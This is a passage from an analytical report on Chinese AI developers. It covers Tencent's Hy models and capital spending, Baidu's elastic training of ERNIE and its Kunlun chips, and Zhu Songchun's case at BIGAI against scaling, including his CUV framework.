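| Hy4 flash | November 2026 | 224 billion, including 64 billion in lookup tables | 12 billion | 1 million |

The two versions of Hy3 are the same size, so the difference between them comes mainly from post-training. Tencent collected feedback from more than 50 products, improved the training data and ran more reinforcement learning. *Hy3*, Tencent's page for the model on the sharing site Hugging Face, reports that on the company's own tests based on real use, the rate of made-up answers fell from 12.5% to 5.4% and the rate of problems in longer conversations fell from 17.4% to 7.9%.

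Tencent enlarged the model, the data and the post-training run for Hy4 preview. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* omits the number of training tokens, so the compute can't be estimated directly. But the model has 2.3 times as many active parameters as Hy3, so each token takes about 2.3 times as much arithmetic. Since Tencent also used more data, pre-training probably took well over 2.3 times as much compute as Hy3's.

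Tencent reduced the computation needed for long inputs much as Alibaba did in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, using a design it credits partly to DeepSeek. For each token, a quick scoring step selects 2,048 earlier tokens, and the model applies full attention only to those. With a million tokens of input, the model skips about 99.8% of the full-attention comparisons. Some layers also reuse another layer's selection. Tencent benefited from starting late here, because DeepSeek had already worked out and published the method.

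The finished Hy4, released on 4 November, had more pre-training and post-training than the preview and could interpret images. Tencent released Hy4 flash, a cheaper model for everyday tasks, two weeks later. Tencent (2026) says the team ran "scaling ladder" experiments for it, which are small training runs of increasing size used to forecast the full run. Tencent reports that Hy4 flash slightly outperforms Hy4 preview and costs a thirteenth as much per task on WorkIndex, the company's own test of office work.

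### How good the models are

Tencent has followed Yao's advice on evaluation and puts a lot of weight on blind comparisons, in which experts rate answers without knowing which model wrote them. To evaluate Hy4 preview, 163 Tencent employees rated answers to 203 engineering tasks on a four-point scale. Hy4 preview averaged 2.99, compared with 2.94 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 2.92 for Z.ai's GLM 5.3, two other Chinese models.

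These margins are too small to show which model is better. Against GLM 5.3, the percentages correspond to 95 wins, 82 losses and 26 ties. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large by chance about one time in three. Against Kimi K3, the result was 104 wins to 83, a gap that would occur by chance about one time in seven. The raters also worked for Tencent, and they judged the models on the kinds of task that its experts had helped build training data for.

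Outside results are more uneven. Jing Daily's *Tencent touts new AI model it claims outperforms Z.AI, Moonshot* (2026) described third-party tests of Hy4 preview as a "messier story". The model ranked 23rd on Code Arena's web development leaderboard. The finished Hy4 did better. Tencent said on 17 November that it ranked second among Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index and first among open models on the Agent Arena leaderboard. The Artificial Analysis scale appears to have changed since Hy3 preview scored 42, so Hy4's rank is more informative than a comparison of scores.

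Coding scores show how far Hy3 had to go. It scored 78 on SWE-bench Verified, about level with Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.6-27B. On DeepSWE it scored only 28, while Alibaba reported 56.6 for Qwen3.8-Max a month later. (The two companies may have used different versions or settings of the test.)

Hy3 preview reached first place by token use on 28 April on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. This popularity is weaker evidence, because Tencent was offering the model there for free at the time.

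UDN's *騰訊混元發布新一代大語言模式Hy4 稱可與智譜、月之暗面媲美* reports that Tencent's Hunyuan team acknowledged a large gap between Hy4 and the best closed models and planned to narrow it by further expanding pre-training and post-training. Hy4 lags in research-level mathematics, long coding tasks, advanced questions about images and the ability to improve itself, according to The News International's *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3*. However, Tencent told IT Brief UK that Hy4 preview had proposed and tested changes to its own training, and had raised the speed of the system that runs it by 31.8%. The speedup was a single gain, like the result of Alibaba's month-long experiment.

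### What Tencent is spending

Tencent's capital expenditure rose abruptly. In the third quarter of 2025 it had fallen 24% from a year earlier, and Yicai Global's *Tencent's Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% as AI Investment Bears Fruit* reports that the supply of chips limited growth in mainland China. In the first half of 2026 Tencent spent more than in the whole of 2025, and in the third quarter it spent almost as much again. World Journal's *AI建設大增 騰訊自由現金流擴至負691億人民幣* reports that analysts had expected 55.4 billion yuan for that quarter.

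The table combines figures from Tencent (2025), China Internet Watch (2026), The Standard (2026) and HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* (2026), in billions of yuan.

| Quarter | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Free cash flow without prepayments | Net cash at end of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 13.0 | 58.5 | – | 102.4 |
| Second, 2026 | 52.8 | −13.8 | 37.6 | 58.2 |
| Third, 2026 | 81.4 | −69.1 | 16.9 | −13.7 |

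In the latest quarter capital expenditure was 39% of revenue, up from 7% a year earlier.

Free cash flow is roughly the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on long-lived assets. Capital expenditure explains only part of the drop. Tencent also paid suppliers in advance for computing power, and it counts these prepayments in operating cash flow, separately from capital expenditure. The prepayments, which are the difference between the two free-cash-flow columns, were 51.4 billion yuan in the second quarter and 86.0 billion in the third. Tencent says they support the Hy models, its office agent WorkBuddy, AI features in its other products and outside customers' demand for cloud services.

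Tencent publishes the figure without prepayments to show that its ordinary business still generates cash. That is reasonable if Tencent is only paying early for computing it will use later. But it has made prepayments two quarters in a row, and they grew by two-thirds. A company whose need for computing keeps growing will probably keep paying in advance, so I would not treat the positive figure as normal.

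Tencent can afford this for now. Its net debt of 13.7 billion yuan is small beside a quarterly profit of 63.6 billion, and in September 2025 its shares in listed companies were worth about 800 billion. Management told analysts in November 2026 that capital expenditure was near its peak, would stay around that level in the fourth quarter and through 2027, and would fall gradually from 2028. At 81.4 billion yuan a quarter, those five quarters would total about 407 billion, more than Alibaba originally pledged to spend over three years.

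### Where the computing power goes

On the second-quarter earnings call, Lau said Tencent allots its computing power first to training the Hy models, then to running WorkBuddy, then to AI features in Weixin, and last to outside cloud customers. He also said Tencent had offers to rent its capacity at a profit of more than 30% but preferred to use it itself.

WorkBuddy takes instructions in ordinary language and does office work such as research, data analysis and writing documents. Tencent says WorkBuddy handled more than 9 billion task requests between March and late October 2026 (Exame, *Tencent lança Hy4*, 2026). After it became popular, Tencent moved money to it from its other new AI products. By the third quarter it had over 10 million daily users, who consumed over 100 trillion tokens a day, or about 10 million each.

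The number is so high because an agent works in steps and usually processes the whole record of its work so far at each one. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and adds 500 tokens to its record each time. The finished record is only 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 10 million tokens in total. Free access also encourages heavy use, and Tencent offered Hy3 free on WorkBuddy until the end of September.

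Most of these tokens probably take little computation, because the system can reuse stored results for text it has already processed. Tencent charges about a twenty-third as much for such input on Hy4 flash as for new input. Even so, the total load is very large. Hy3 needs about 42 billion operations per token, two for each active parameter. If Hy3 handled all 100 trillion tokens and stored results covered 90% of them, the rest would take about 4 × 10^23 operations a day. A week of this would match the estimated pre-training compute of Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base. The real figure depends on how much of the work goes to other models and how much the system can store.

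Chips that are serving users cannot train the next model, which is the problem Lin Junyang described at Alibaba. Tencent can reduce this conflict by using less computing power per task, as it did with Hy4 flash, which also writes about half as many tokens per task after reinforcement learning. It can also divide the work between types of chip. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said that WorkBuddy and the service that sells access to models can run on Chinese-made chips, which should leave more of the advanced foreign ones for training. Tencent still expects chip limits to delay the model after Hy4.

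Tencent may also be loosening its order of priority for computing power. Outside customers had the lowest priority in the second quarter, but Ma said that Tencent allotted more computing power to selling model access and renting out GPUs in the third, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* (2026). The change brought in money, with cloud revenue rising 35%.

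### When the spending will pay

Tencent's new AI products, which include Hy, WorkBuddy and the chatbot Yuanbao, reduced operating profit by 8.8 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 and 10.5 billion in the second. Adjusted net profit fell about 6% in the third quarter. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts expected the focus on AI to add no profit in 2026. By early November, Tencent had lost about 35% of its market value that year.

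AI already earns Tencent money in advertising, where better models for choosing which ad to show helped raise revenue by 22% in the second quarter and 19% in the third. This is a weak reason to build a leading language model, because choosing ads probably does not require one.

Lau says that use comes first, then revenue, then profit. Asked when the profit would arrive, he said that nobody knew, because the industry was in the middle of a technological revolution. WorkBuddy's paying users already bring gross margins similar to those of Tencent's cloud business, which is some early evidence for the sequence. Management also argues that data centres stay useful for years, and expects the pressure on profits to ease by 2028. By then it thinks equipment will be much cheaper and each chip will do more work, as ITHome (2026) reports.

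If the products disappoint, Tencent could rent out the chips, which Mitchell said would recover their depreciation "almost immediately". This fallback is strong while computing power is scarce. But if equipment becomes much cheaper by 2028, about when the fallback might be needed, customers will pay less to rent chips that Tencent bought at 2026 prices.

It is less clear that Tencent needs a leading model of its own. WorkBuddy also lets users choose GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek models, and Lau said Hy3 could become its main model if it solved most users' problems at a reasonable cost. Tencent could therefore have a successful product, and a use for its chips, without a leading model. The risk is that the labs behind those other models are building their own agents. When a Bernstein analyst pressed Lau on this, he replied that WorkBuddy's depth as a product and its choice of models would protect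 it. A good in-house model would make Tencent less dependent on its competitors. Hy4 flash gives it a cheap model for everyday work, which Tencent says costs an eighth as much per WorkIndex task as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

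## Baidu: reusing one large training run

Baidu is much smaller than Alibaba or Tencent. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 30.8 billion yuan, less than 40% of Tencent's capital expenditure that quarter. It cannot match their spending, so its plan depends on getting more out of each large training run. Baidu trains one very large model, derives cheaper ones from it, runs models on chips of its own design, and judges the results by how much people use them in products.

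### Robin Li's two directions

Robin Li, Baidu's founder and chief executive, said at the company's annual conference in Beijing on 12 November 2026 that large models were developing in two directions (黃, 2026, in Chinese). One was to "break through upwards and raise the limit of intelligence", and the other was to "take root in practice and release value for industry". He said Baidu would keep investing in its next frontier model and would also develop models and agents together so that the models suited real applications.

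In November 2025 Li compared the AI industry to a pyramid in which chipmakers at the base take most of the value, and called this unhealthy and unsustainable. He wanted to turn the pyramid upside down. Models should create ten times as much value as chipmakers earn, and applications a hundred times as much, as am730's *百度李彥宏回應AI泡沫質疑* reports.

This is also the basis of Li's warnings about an AI bubble. In October 2024 he called a bubble inevitable and fairly healthy, and expected it to clear out fake products and leave perhaps 1% of companies to become huge (Nasir, *Baidu CEO warns AI is just an inevitable bubble*). By 17 November 2026 he was more worried. Speaking in Shenzhen before a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, he said that most companies had seen no rise in revenue or profit from adopting AI, and that unless this changed, fears of a bubble "could well become a reality" (CNA, *Head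 of China's Baidu warns of AI 'bubble' ahead of APEC talks*).

Li's explanation is that companies have adopted AI without reorganising their work around it, like a factory that installs an electric motor but keeps its old layout. He wants them to reorganise around agents and to count daily active agents, because token counts measure cost, not output. 聯合新聞網's *百度李彥宏：AI發展「下一幕」是智慧組織、重新設計新廠房* (2026) reports that Baidu's daily active agents rose from 5,000 to 37,000 in a year, and the tasks they completed rose from 84,000 a week to more than a million, or about 27 a week for each agent. Counting active agents comes closer to measuring useful work than counting tokens does, but it still leaves out profit, which Li says is missing.

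Baidu's revenue is moving in the opposite direction from his inverted pyramid. In its third-quarter results, Baidu (2026) reported that revenue from AI cloud infrastructure rose 94% to 8.2 billion yuan, while revenue from AI applications was flat at 2.6 billion. Infrastructure now brings in more than three times as much as applications, up from 1.6 times a year earlier. Revenue from all the AI businesses together grew by 3.6 billion yuan over the year, but revenue from Baidu's older businesses fell by 3.1 billion.

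### From ERNIE 3.0 Titan to ERNIE 5.0

Baidu was building very large models well before ChatGPT. In December 2021 it presented ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a dense model with 260 billion parameters, between GPT-3 and Gopher in size. Baidu developed it with Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen. To get cheaper models from the same run, Baidu trained smaller "student" models alongside the large one.

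ERNIE 5.0 has about nine times as many parameters as Titan, but its mixture-of-experts design uses fewer than 72 billion of them per token, so each token takes less than a third of the arithmetic that Titan needs. Baidu trained it on text, images, audio and video from the start. Wang and colleagues at Baidu explain that when developers add images or sound to a finished language model, improving one ability often weakens another.

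Baidu's test results suggest that pre-training went better than post-training. Before post-training, ERNIE 5.0 scored 31.9 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, against 24.9 for a DeepSeek base model. After post-training it scored 76.2, behind DeepSeek's finished V3.2 at 81.1. ERNIE 5.0 kept its lead in factual knowledge, where having more parameters helps most. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 74.0, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 69.3.

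| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pre-training | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 5.0 | January 2026 | about 2.4 trillion | under 72 billion | from scratch | closed |
| ERNIE 5.1 | May 2026 | about 800 billion | under about 36 billion | extracted from ERNIE 5.0 | closed |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash | November 2026 (preview) | 280 billion | 14 billion | from scratch | open |

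The figures for ERNIE 5.1 are estimates, because Baidu said only that the model has roughly a third of ERNIE 5.0's total parameters and half its active ones.

### How elastic training works

Companies with many kinds of customers need models of several sizes. They usually train a large model and then compress it separately for each smaller size, either by removing parts or by training a smaller model to imitate it. Baidu's alternative, elastic training, prepares the smaller models during the original run.

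The idea is that a large model contains many smaller ones. If some layers or experts are left out, what remains is still a complete network, though normally a bad one, because its parts learned to work with the missing ones. Elastic training makes the parts practise without each other. For each training example, the system may change the network in three ways:

- Depth. The example passes through every layer 75% of the time and through fewer layers the other 25%.
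- Number of experts. All the experts are available 80% of the time, and a random subset the other 20%.
- Experts used per token. The routing component picks the usual number of experts 80% of the time and fewer the other 20%.

If the system makes these choices independently, 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 48%, of the examples use the full model. The rest use some smaller version. All the versions share one set of weights, so a correction that an example produces in a small version also changes the large one. The training minimises the average loss over the whole family:

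average over c of L(θ_c)

Here θ stands for the shared weights, c for a choice of depth, number of experts, and experts per token, and θ_c for the weights used under that choice.

Wang and colleagues first tried this on a small model with 3.2 billion parameters, which they trained on 250 billion tokens. They tested each kind of change separately and measured the loss.

| What varied | Ordinary training, full size | Elastic training, full size | Elastic training, reduced size |
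|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1.945 | 1.941 | 2.137 (12 of 16 layers) |
| Number of experts | 1.957 | 1.964 | 2.218 (32 of 64 experts) |
| Experts per token | 1.945 | 1.969 | 1.971 (4 of 8), 2.003 (2 of 8), 2.175 (1 of 8) |

Sharing weights with smaller versions did the full-size model little or no harm. Halving the number of experts per token also barely raised the loss, but removing a quarter of the layers raised it by 10%. On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to dense models, an increase of that size would correspond to a model about three and a half times smaller. The experiment did not include a 12-layer model trained on its own, which would have been a useful comparison.

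An extracted model therefore needs more training before it is any good. Baidu's full procedure has four steps:

1. Pre-train the whole family together, on passages of up to 8,000 tokens.
2. Choose a combination of depth, experts and experts per token, and copy out the weights it uses.
3. Continue pre-training the copy on longer passages, of up to 128,000 tokens.
4. Post-train it like any other model.

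Wang and colleagues tested the procedure on an experimental version of ERNIE 5.0. They extracted a model with 35.8% of its parameters and 53.7% of its active parameters, then gave both models the same later training. The small model averaged 75.17 over seven tests, and the full one averaged 75.55. The small model scored more than two points lower on programming and on customer-service tasks with tools, but slightly higher on several image tests. ERNIE 5.1 has nearly the same proportions, so it probably came from the same or a very similar extraction.

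The team also tried keeping the full model but using only a quarter of the usual experts per token. The average fell to 74.43, and the model generated text more than 15% faster. The speedup is modest because running the experts is only part of producing a token.

### What the 6% leaves out

When Baidu released ERNIE 5.1, it said that pre-training had cost 6% as much as for industry models of similar scale, according to CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1 with pre-training cost at only 6% of industry* (2026). The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs* points out that Baidu had already done the heavy computing for ERNIE 5.0. The 6% figure is so low because it excludes that earlier work, which made up most of the pre-training.

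As a rough calculation, if pre-training a model of ERNIE 5.1's size in the ordinary way takes 100 units of compute, pre-training ERNIE 5.0 on the same number of tokens would take about 200, because it has about twice as many active parameters. ERNIE 5.1 then adds 6, for a total of about 206. Training the two models separately would have taken about 300, so Baidu saved about a third, if it wanted both. A company that wanted only the smaller model would have used about twice as much compute by Baidu's route.

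Each additional model adds only a few units, so Baidu gains more from reuse if it derives more models from ERNIE 5.0 before the design goes out of date.

### Specialists that train one model

Pre-training ERNIE 5.1 took little compute, but Baidu still had to do all of the post-training. The main difficulty there was what Baidu calls the seesaw effect, in which training one skill damages another. Cheng and colleagues ran into the same problem with their Qwen model. To avoid this, Baidu trained the skills separately and then combined them, in a four-stage process.

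1. The model learns from example answers in conversation, programming, mathematics and the use of tools.
2. Baidu makes copies and trains each with reinforcement learning on one speciality: code, reasoning or agent work. (These specialists are whole models, unlike the experts inside a mixture of experts.)
3. A single "student" model learns from all the specialists. It writes its own answers, and the training compares its choice of each token with the probabilities the specialists would have given.
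4. The student goes through more reinforcement learning, on open-ended conversation and creative writing.

The comparison in the third stage uses a quantity called reverse KL divergence:

KL = Σ p_S(x) × ln( p_S(x) / p_T(x) )

The sum runs over every possible next token x, and p_S(x) and p_T(x) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give it. If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, that token adds 0.5 × ln 10, or about 1.15, a large penalty. If the probabilities are swapped, the token adds about −0.12. The student therefore mostly learns to avoid tokens its teachers consider unlikely, and it can do this by sticking to a narrow range of safe answers. This fits Baidu's reason for adding the fourth stage, which was that answers after the third tended to be too polished and lacked variety.

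Baidu also had to keep chips from sitting idle during reinforcement learning. For ERNIE 5.0, generating the practice answers took more than 90% of the time, and a few long answers could hold up a whole batch. Baidu had idle chips start on later batches while the slow answers finished, and it kept the problems in their original order. Dropping the slow answers would also have kept the chips busy, but it would have biased the training towards easy problems. For ERNIE 5.1, Baidu went further and ran the stages of reinforcement learning as separate systems, much as Alibaba did for Qwen3.5.

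### ERNIE 5.5 and the turn to open weights

Baidu pre-trained its next model, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, from scratch on several thousand chips, according to IT之家, rather than extracting it from ERNIE 5.0. The reason is probably the new model's design. Most of its layers work on text compressed 128-fold, so it cannot simply reuse weights from a model without that compression.

The new model also beat the old one on several tests, although it has less than an eighth of the parameters. The table compares the two base models, using scores from Wang and colleagues and from ChinaTechNews.

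| Test | Skill | ERNIE 5.0 base | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | general knowledge | 90.6 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder general knowledge | 75.6 | 78.4 |
| HumanEval+ | programming | 80.9 | 82.3 |
| MBPP+ | programming | 79.1 | 81.5 |

Baidu may have run the two sets of tests differently, and the margins are small. Still, a much cheaper model with a better design and more recent data seems to have caught up with the much larger one in under a year. Extraction saves money within one generation of models, but it cannot add improvements made after the original run. The smaller model is weaker at recalling facts, scoring slightly below DeepSeek's comparable base model on SimpleQA.

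ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base is also open-weight, which is a change for Baidu. Li had repeatedly argued that only closed models made commercial sense, but Baidu opened ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025 under pressure from the popularity of DeepSeek and other open rivals. It kept the weights of ERNIE 5.0 and 5.1 closed, so outsiders could not check its efficiency claims for either. Baidu released ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base in November 2026 and a first post-trained version, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, on 24 November, both with open weights under the Apache 2.0 licence.

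Baidu has opened its smaller models and kept the largest ones closed, as Alibaba has mostly done. Openness is also less of a financial risk than it was when Li made his argument, because Baidu now earns far more from renting out computing than from AI applications, and customers can rent computing for any developer's model. At its November conference, Baidu announced Token Exchange, a marketplace where various companies can sell access to their models.

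### The Kunlun chips

Baidu designs AI chips through a subsidiary, Kunlunxin, which it plans to list on the stock market. Its newest chip, the M100, is for running models (inference). Li expects inference to be the main source of long-term growth for AI chips because agents use so many tokens. On 12 November Baidu described the M100 as already on the market. Four days later, it said in its results statement that it expected the chip to be ready for volume production by the end of 2026. Both statements can be true if only small numbers have reached customers, but in that case Baidu has done little of its computing on the M100 so far.

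The M300, a more powerful chip for both training and inference, is due in 2027, and several chips with a new architecture are due by 2028. Baidu has not published the M300's specifications. It also plans a 1,024-chip system for 2027, with eight cabinets of 128 chips joined by optical links. An unnamed source said the system would use the M300, according to 东方财富网's *百度明年上市1024卡超节点，称支持五万亿参数模型训练* (2026).

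Baidu says the system will support training models with five trillion parameters, which is believable as far as memory is concerned. Training software stores several numbers for each parameter, including its value, the latest correction and a running average of earlier corrections. At 12 bytes per parameter, five trillion parameters take up 60 terabytes, or about 60 gigabytes per chip. Alibaba's V900 already has more than three times that much memory.

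Finishing the training is much harder. If 3% of the parameters were active, as in ERNIE 5.0, and Baidu trained on the 33.5 trillion tokens it used for ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, the rule from the first section would give about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. At an assumed sustained rate of 10^15 operations a second per chip, one system would need about eleven months. In practice, Baidu would have to connect many systems.

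It is also unclear how much Baidu trains on its own chips today. IT之家 reports that a key part of the software behind ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base supports "SM90" and "SM100", Nvidia's labels for two generations of its chips. This suggests that Baidu trained the model on Nvidia hardware, although it may have written the software for outside users with Nvidia chips.

Kunlunxin is doing better as a business. Baidu has sold more than 30 clusters of Kunlun chips, of unstated size, and someone at Kunlunxin said in June that outside customers already bought more than Baidu did. Tencent is one of those customers. The chips also run Tencent's Hy3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, so Baidu can make money when rival models succeed. Shen Dou, who runs Baidu's cloud business, expects Chinese AI chips to stay in short supply for some time, which should help sales (ServerNews' *Baidu полагается на производство ИИ-чипов Kunlunxin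 на фоне запретов США* (2026)).

### The promise to return to the top tier

In August 2026 Baidu's management told investors that ERNIE would return to the top tier of AI models. TechNode's *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026) noted that this was a target Baidu had not achieved. 联合早报's *百度营收连续第五个季度下滑 在AI领域持续落后竞争对手* reported that Bloomberg placed ERNIE behind Moonshot and other makers of open-weight models. Bloomberg analyst Robert Lea doubted that Baidu was big enough to compete with China's larger platforms.

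The Decoder's *Ernie 5.0* (2026) reports that in January ERNIE ranked eighth in the world and first among Chinese models on LMArena, where users choose between two anonymous answers. In May a preview of ERNIE 5.1 scored 1,476, 16 points more than ERNIE 5.0 had, but ranked only 13th because rivals' models had improved more. ERNIE 5.1 came fourth in the world and first among Chinese models on a separate leaderboard for answers that use web search, a useful strength for a search company.

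In November ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview came fourth among Chinese models on Code Arena's web development leaderboard. It scored 1,668, two points below Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and ten above Kimi K3. On such scales a ten-point lead usually means that users prefer the higher-scoring model about 51 times in 100, so the three models are effectively tied. That is impressive for ERNIE, which has 14 billion active parameters compared with Qwen3.8-Max's 95 billion.

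The gap is wider on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where IT之家's *百度文心 5.5 Flash Preview 正式开源* lists the preview at 46.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 63.6. The preview beat Opus 5.5 by 61.9 to 58.0 on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of business tasks. Baidu calls the preview an intermediate version and warns that some abilities may still be undertrained, so the finished model should do better.

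The larger test will be the next frontier model, which Li promised in November. Baidu will have to build it on a tight budget. The company spent 4.8 billion yuan on research and development in the third quarter, 7% less than a year earlier, and made an operating profit of only 626 million yuan.

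## The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence: the case against scaling

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all plan to train larger models than they have now. BIGAI's director, Zhu Songchun (who publishes in English as Song-Chun Zhu), does not believe larger models alone will ever amount to general intelligence. He came to this view after years of building large datasets.

### How Zhu turned against big data

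Zhu completed a doctorate at Harvard in 1996 and became known for his work in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In 2004 he co-founded the Lotus Hill Institute in his home town in Hubei province to build large sets of labelled images, as Thao and Ngo (2025) recount in *‘I have to do it’*. By 2010 he had closed it, convinced that big datasets and machine learning could not create true intelligence by themselves. Two years later a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest and set off the deep learning boom. "Just as I turned my back to big data, it exploded," Zhu wrote to David Mumford, the mathematician who supervised his doctorate.

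After 18 years at UCLA, Zhu moved to Beijing in August 2020, telling a friend that China was offering him resources he could never get in the United States. Beijing's city government agreed to fund BIGAI, and the Ministry of Science and Technology also backed it, according to *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025). People close to Zhu told The Guardian that he had received several hundred million dollars in research funding over five years. That is generous for a research institute, but Tencent spent a similar amount on capital expenditure every few days in the third quarter of 2026.

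CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes premises with room for 1,000 staff and an operational merger with the AI centres of Peking and Tsinghua universities. CSET wrote this before April 2024, so the staffing may have changed a good deal. The institute still had close links with Peking University in January 2025, when Zhu was dean of both the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and its School of Intelligence Science.

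In January 2024 Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives asked UCLA, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense for documents about Zhu's grants. They were following up a Newsweek investigation, which had counted at least $30 million in federal grants for research he led, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024). Newsweek also found that a project he had once led received $1.2 million from the Office of Naval Research in 2021, the year after he left.

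The lawmakers objected that the agencies had kept funding Zhu after he set up an institute near Wuhan (probably Lotus Hill) and joined a Chinese talent recruitment programme. McKenzie (2024), a reporter at the American Institute of Physics, writes that he joined the programme in 2010. The committee's announcement does not accuse Zhu of breaking any law and includes no reply from him.

### The crow and the parrot

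Zhu set out his argument at length in *AI: The Era of Big Integration*, an essay he published in English while still at UCLA. He reduces the view he opposes to one line:

AI ≠ Big Data + Computing Power + Deep Learning

He compares systems trained on big data to parrots, which can repeat a phrase they hear often enough but cannot connect the words to objects, people or causes. He wants to build intelligence closer to a crow's. His example comes from two Japanese researchers, Nihei and Higuchi, who studied carrion crows that use cars to crack nuts.

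A crow finds a nut but cannot break it by dropping it. It leaves the nut on a road, where a car crushes the shell, but the traffic makes the kernel dangerous to fetch. The crow watches a junction and learns that cars sometimes stop there when the lights change. It moves to a wire above a crosswalk elsewhere, drops a nut, waits for a car to crack it and for the traffic to stop, and walks out to eat.

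Zhu points out that nobody gave the crow labelled examples, and that it could not learn about traffic by being run over, because that would kill it. It also applied what it had learned at one junction to another. A crow's brain does all this on 0.1 to 0.2 watts, and a human brain uses 10 to 25. He concludes that a machine with general abilities that needs little data and power must be possible, because animals with these traits already exist.

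The story is weaker evidence of how the crow does it. Zhu credits the bird with some understanding of how lights, crosswalks and cars affect one another, but a bird that had only learned that cars stand still while people are crossing would behave the same way. His own account also includes "gentle trial and error".

The bigger difficulty, which Zhu raises himself, is that a crow does not start from nothing. He writes that human learning has had three phases: billions of years of evolution, the build-up of culture, and the decades of an individual life. AI researchers, he says, usually consider only the last. He then asks whether evolution is simply big data too, and whether copying it with enough data could produce human-level AI.

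He answers mostly with more questions, about how many tasks drive human beings and how to describe the space of possible tasks, which he says psychologists have not settled. So the essay does not quite rule out that a very large training run could give a model some of what evolution gave the crow.

Zhu calls the parrot mode commercially viable for some applications, but he argues that scientists should aim at something else.

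### Causes, goals and an endless list of tasks

Zhu's phrase "big data for small tasks" described systems such as face recognition, where developers may use billions of examples to train a model that does one thing. Language models made that description out of date, since a single model can translate, summarise and write code. Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), including Zhu, restated the case after GPT-4 in *The Tong Test*. They accept that language models come close to human performance on text and can generalise across language tasks, but argue that the models still lack several things.

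One is an understanding of causes. Zhu distinguishes observational data, which show what tends to occur together, from experimental data, which link causes to effects. A long recording of a road junction would show that cars stop and people walk at about the same time, but it would not by itself show whether the lights or the people make the cars stop. Someone who could press the crossing button would find out at once. Peng and colleagues cite studies in which language models did worse than children at tasks involving objects, other people's beliefs and especially causes. They suggest that these skills may require a body and self-initiated exploration.

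Another objection concerns goals. A language model works when somebody prompts it. Peng and colleagues imagine a household robot that comes across a crying baby, a hundred-dollar bill on the floor beside a spilled cup of coffee, or a small child asking for sharp scissors. Nobody can list every such case in advance, so they want a machine that notices for itself what needs doing and has some idea of why it matters.

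Their third objection is about what "general" means. They ask why 101 tasks would make a system general if 100 do not, and conclude that a general system must handle infinitely many. This argument proves less than it seems to, because the same reasoning would show that no number of grains makes a heap. They need a system that can handle tasks it has never met, and one can test that with a finite number of tasks.

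Zhu also objects to scaling on economic grounds. CSET reports that he considers big-data language models "economically infeasible" as well as misguided in method. In an interview with Yuan (2025, *Song-Chun Zhu*), he called it a misconception that general AI is just big data, big compute and large models, with compute deciding the outcome. He thought this view neglected better algorithms, better data and practical uses. He also said that a "U.S.-dominated narrative" presents data, computing power and chips as barriers that other countries cannot cross, which draws capital to American companies. He may be right that American companies profit from a belief in scaling, but that has no bearing on whether scaling works.

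BIGAI and Peking University supported a feature in the journal *Science*, which BIGAI reprints in *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*. The feature presented DeepSeek's success in January 2025 as good news for Zhu, because DeepSeek had used so little computing power. But DeepSeek's chatbot runs on a language model trained on an enormous body of text. Its low cost shows that developers can scale more efficiently, which Baidu and Alibaba also believe.

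### The CUV framework

In Zhu's "small data, big task" approach, the machine's own values lead it to the tasks it learns from. ICLR's *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of a talk he gave at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, describes an agent with three connected parts:

- C, the cognitive architecture, which covers how the agent reasons, decides and learns.
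- U, a set of "potential functions" for its skills, meaning how well it understands its surroundings and can act in them.
- V, a set of value functions, which give it motives.

Writers often expand CUV as cognition, utility and value, which is a little misleading because what economists call utility is closer to V. Any agent is a point in the space of possible (C, U, V) combinations, and learning moves it through that space.

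Peng and colleagues use the example of a monkey to explain how the parts produce behaviour. Hunger, which is a value, creates the goal of getting a banana. Gravity and the monkey's body limit what it can do, so it cannot jump two metres straight up. It can satisfy its hunger within those limits by climbing the tree. The researchers call this the value-causality-behaviour chain, and think it may be the root of intelligence in general.

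A value in V is a standing preference, for example for tidiness over mess, which holds whatever the task and can give rise to new tasks. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect if it keeps to its current way of acting, so it depends on the task the developer has set. Peng and colleagues arrange the values in V in five levels, from survival to the good of the group.

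An agent like this needs a description of what a task is. Peng and colleagues define one as a pair of conditions:

T = (φ_initial, φ_target)

φ = { s : f_i(s) = t_i for i = 1, …, k }

Here s is a complete state of the environment, each f_i measures one feature of it, and t_i is the value that feature must have. For the task of filling a cup, the feature is the amount of water in the cup. φ_initial contains every state in which the cup is empty, and φ_target contains every state in which it is full. The definition uses sets of states because the room, the cup's colour and the time of day can all vary. Features can also be social, such as the probability another person assigns to the cup being in the kitchen.

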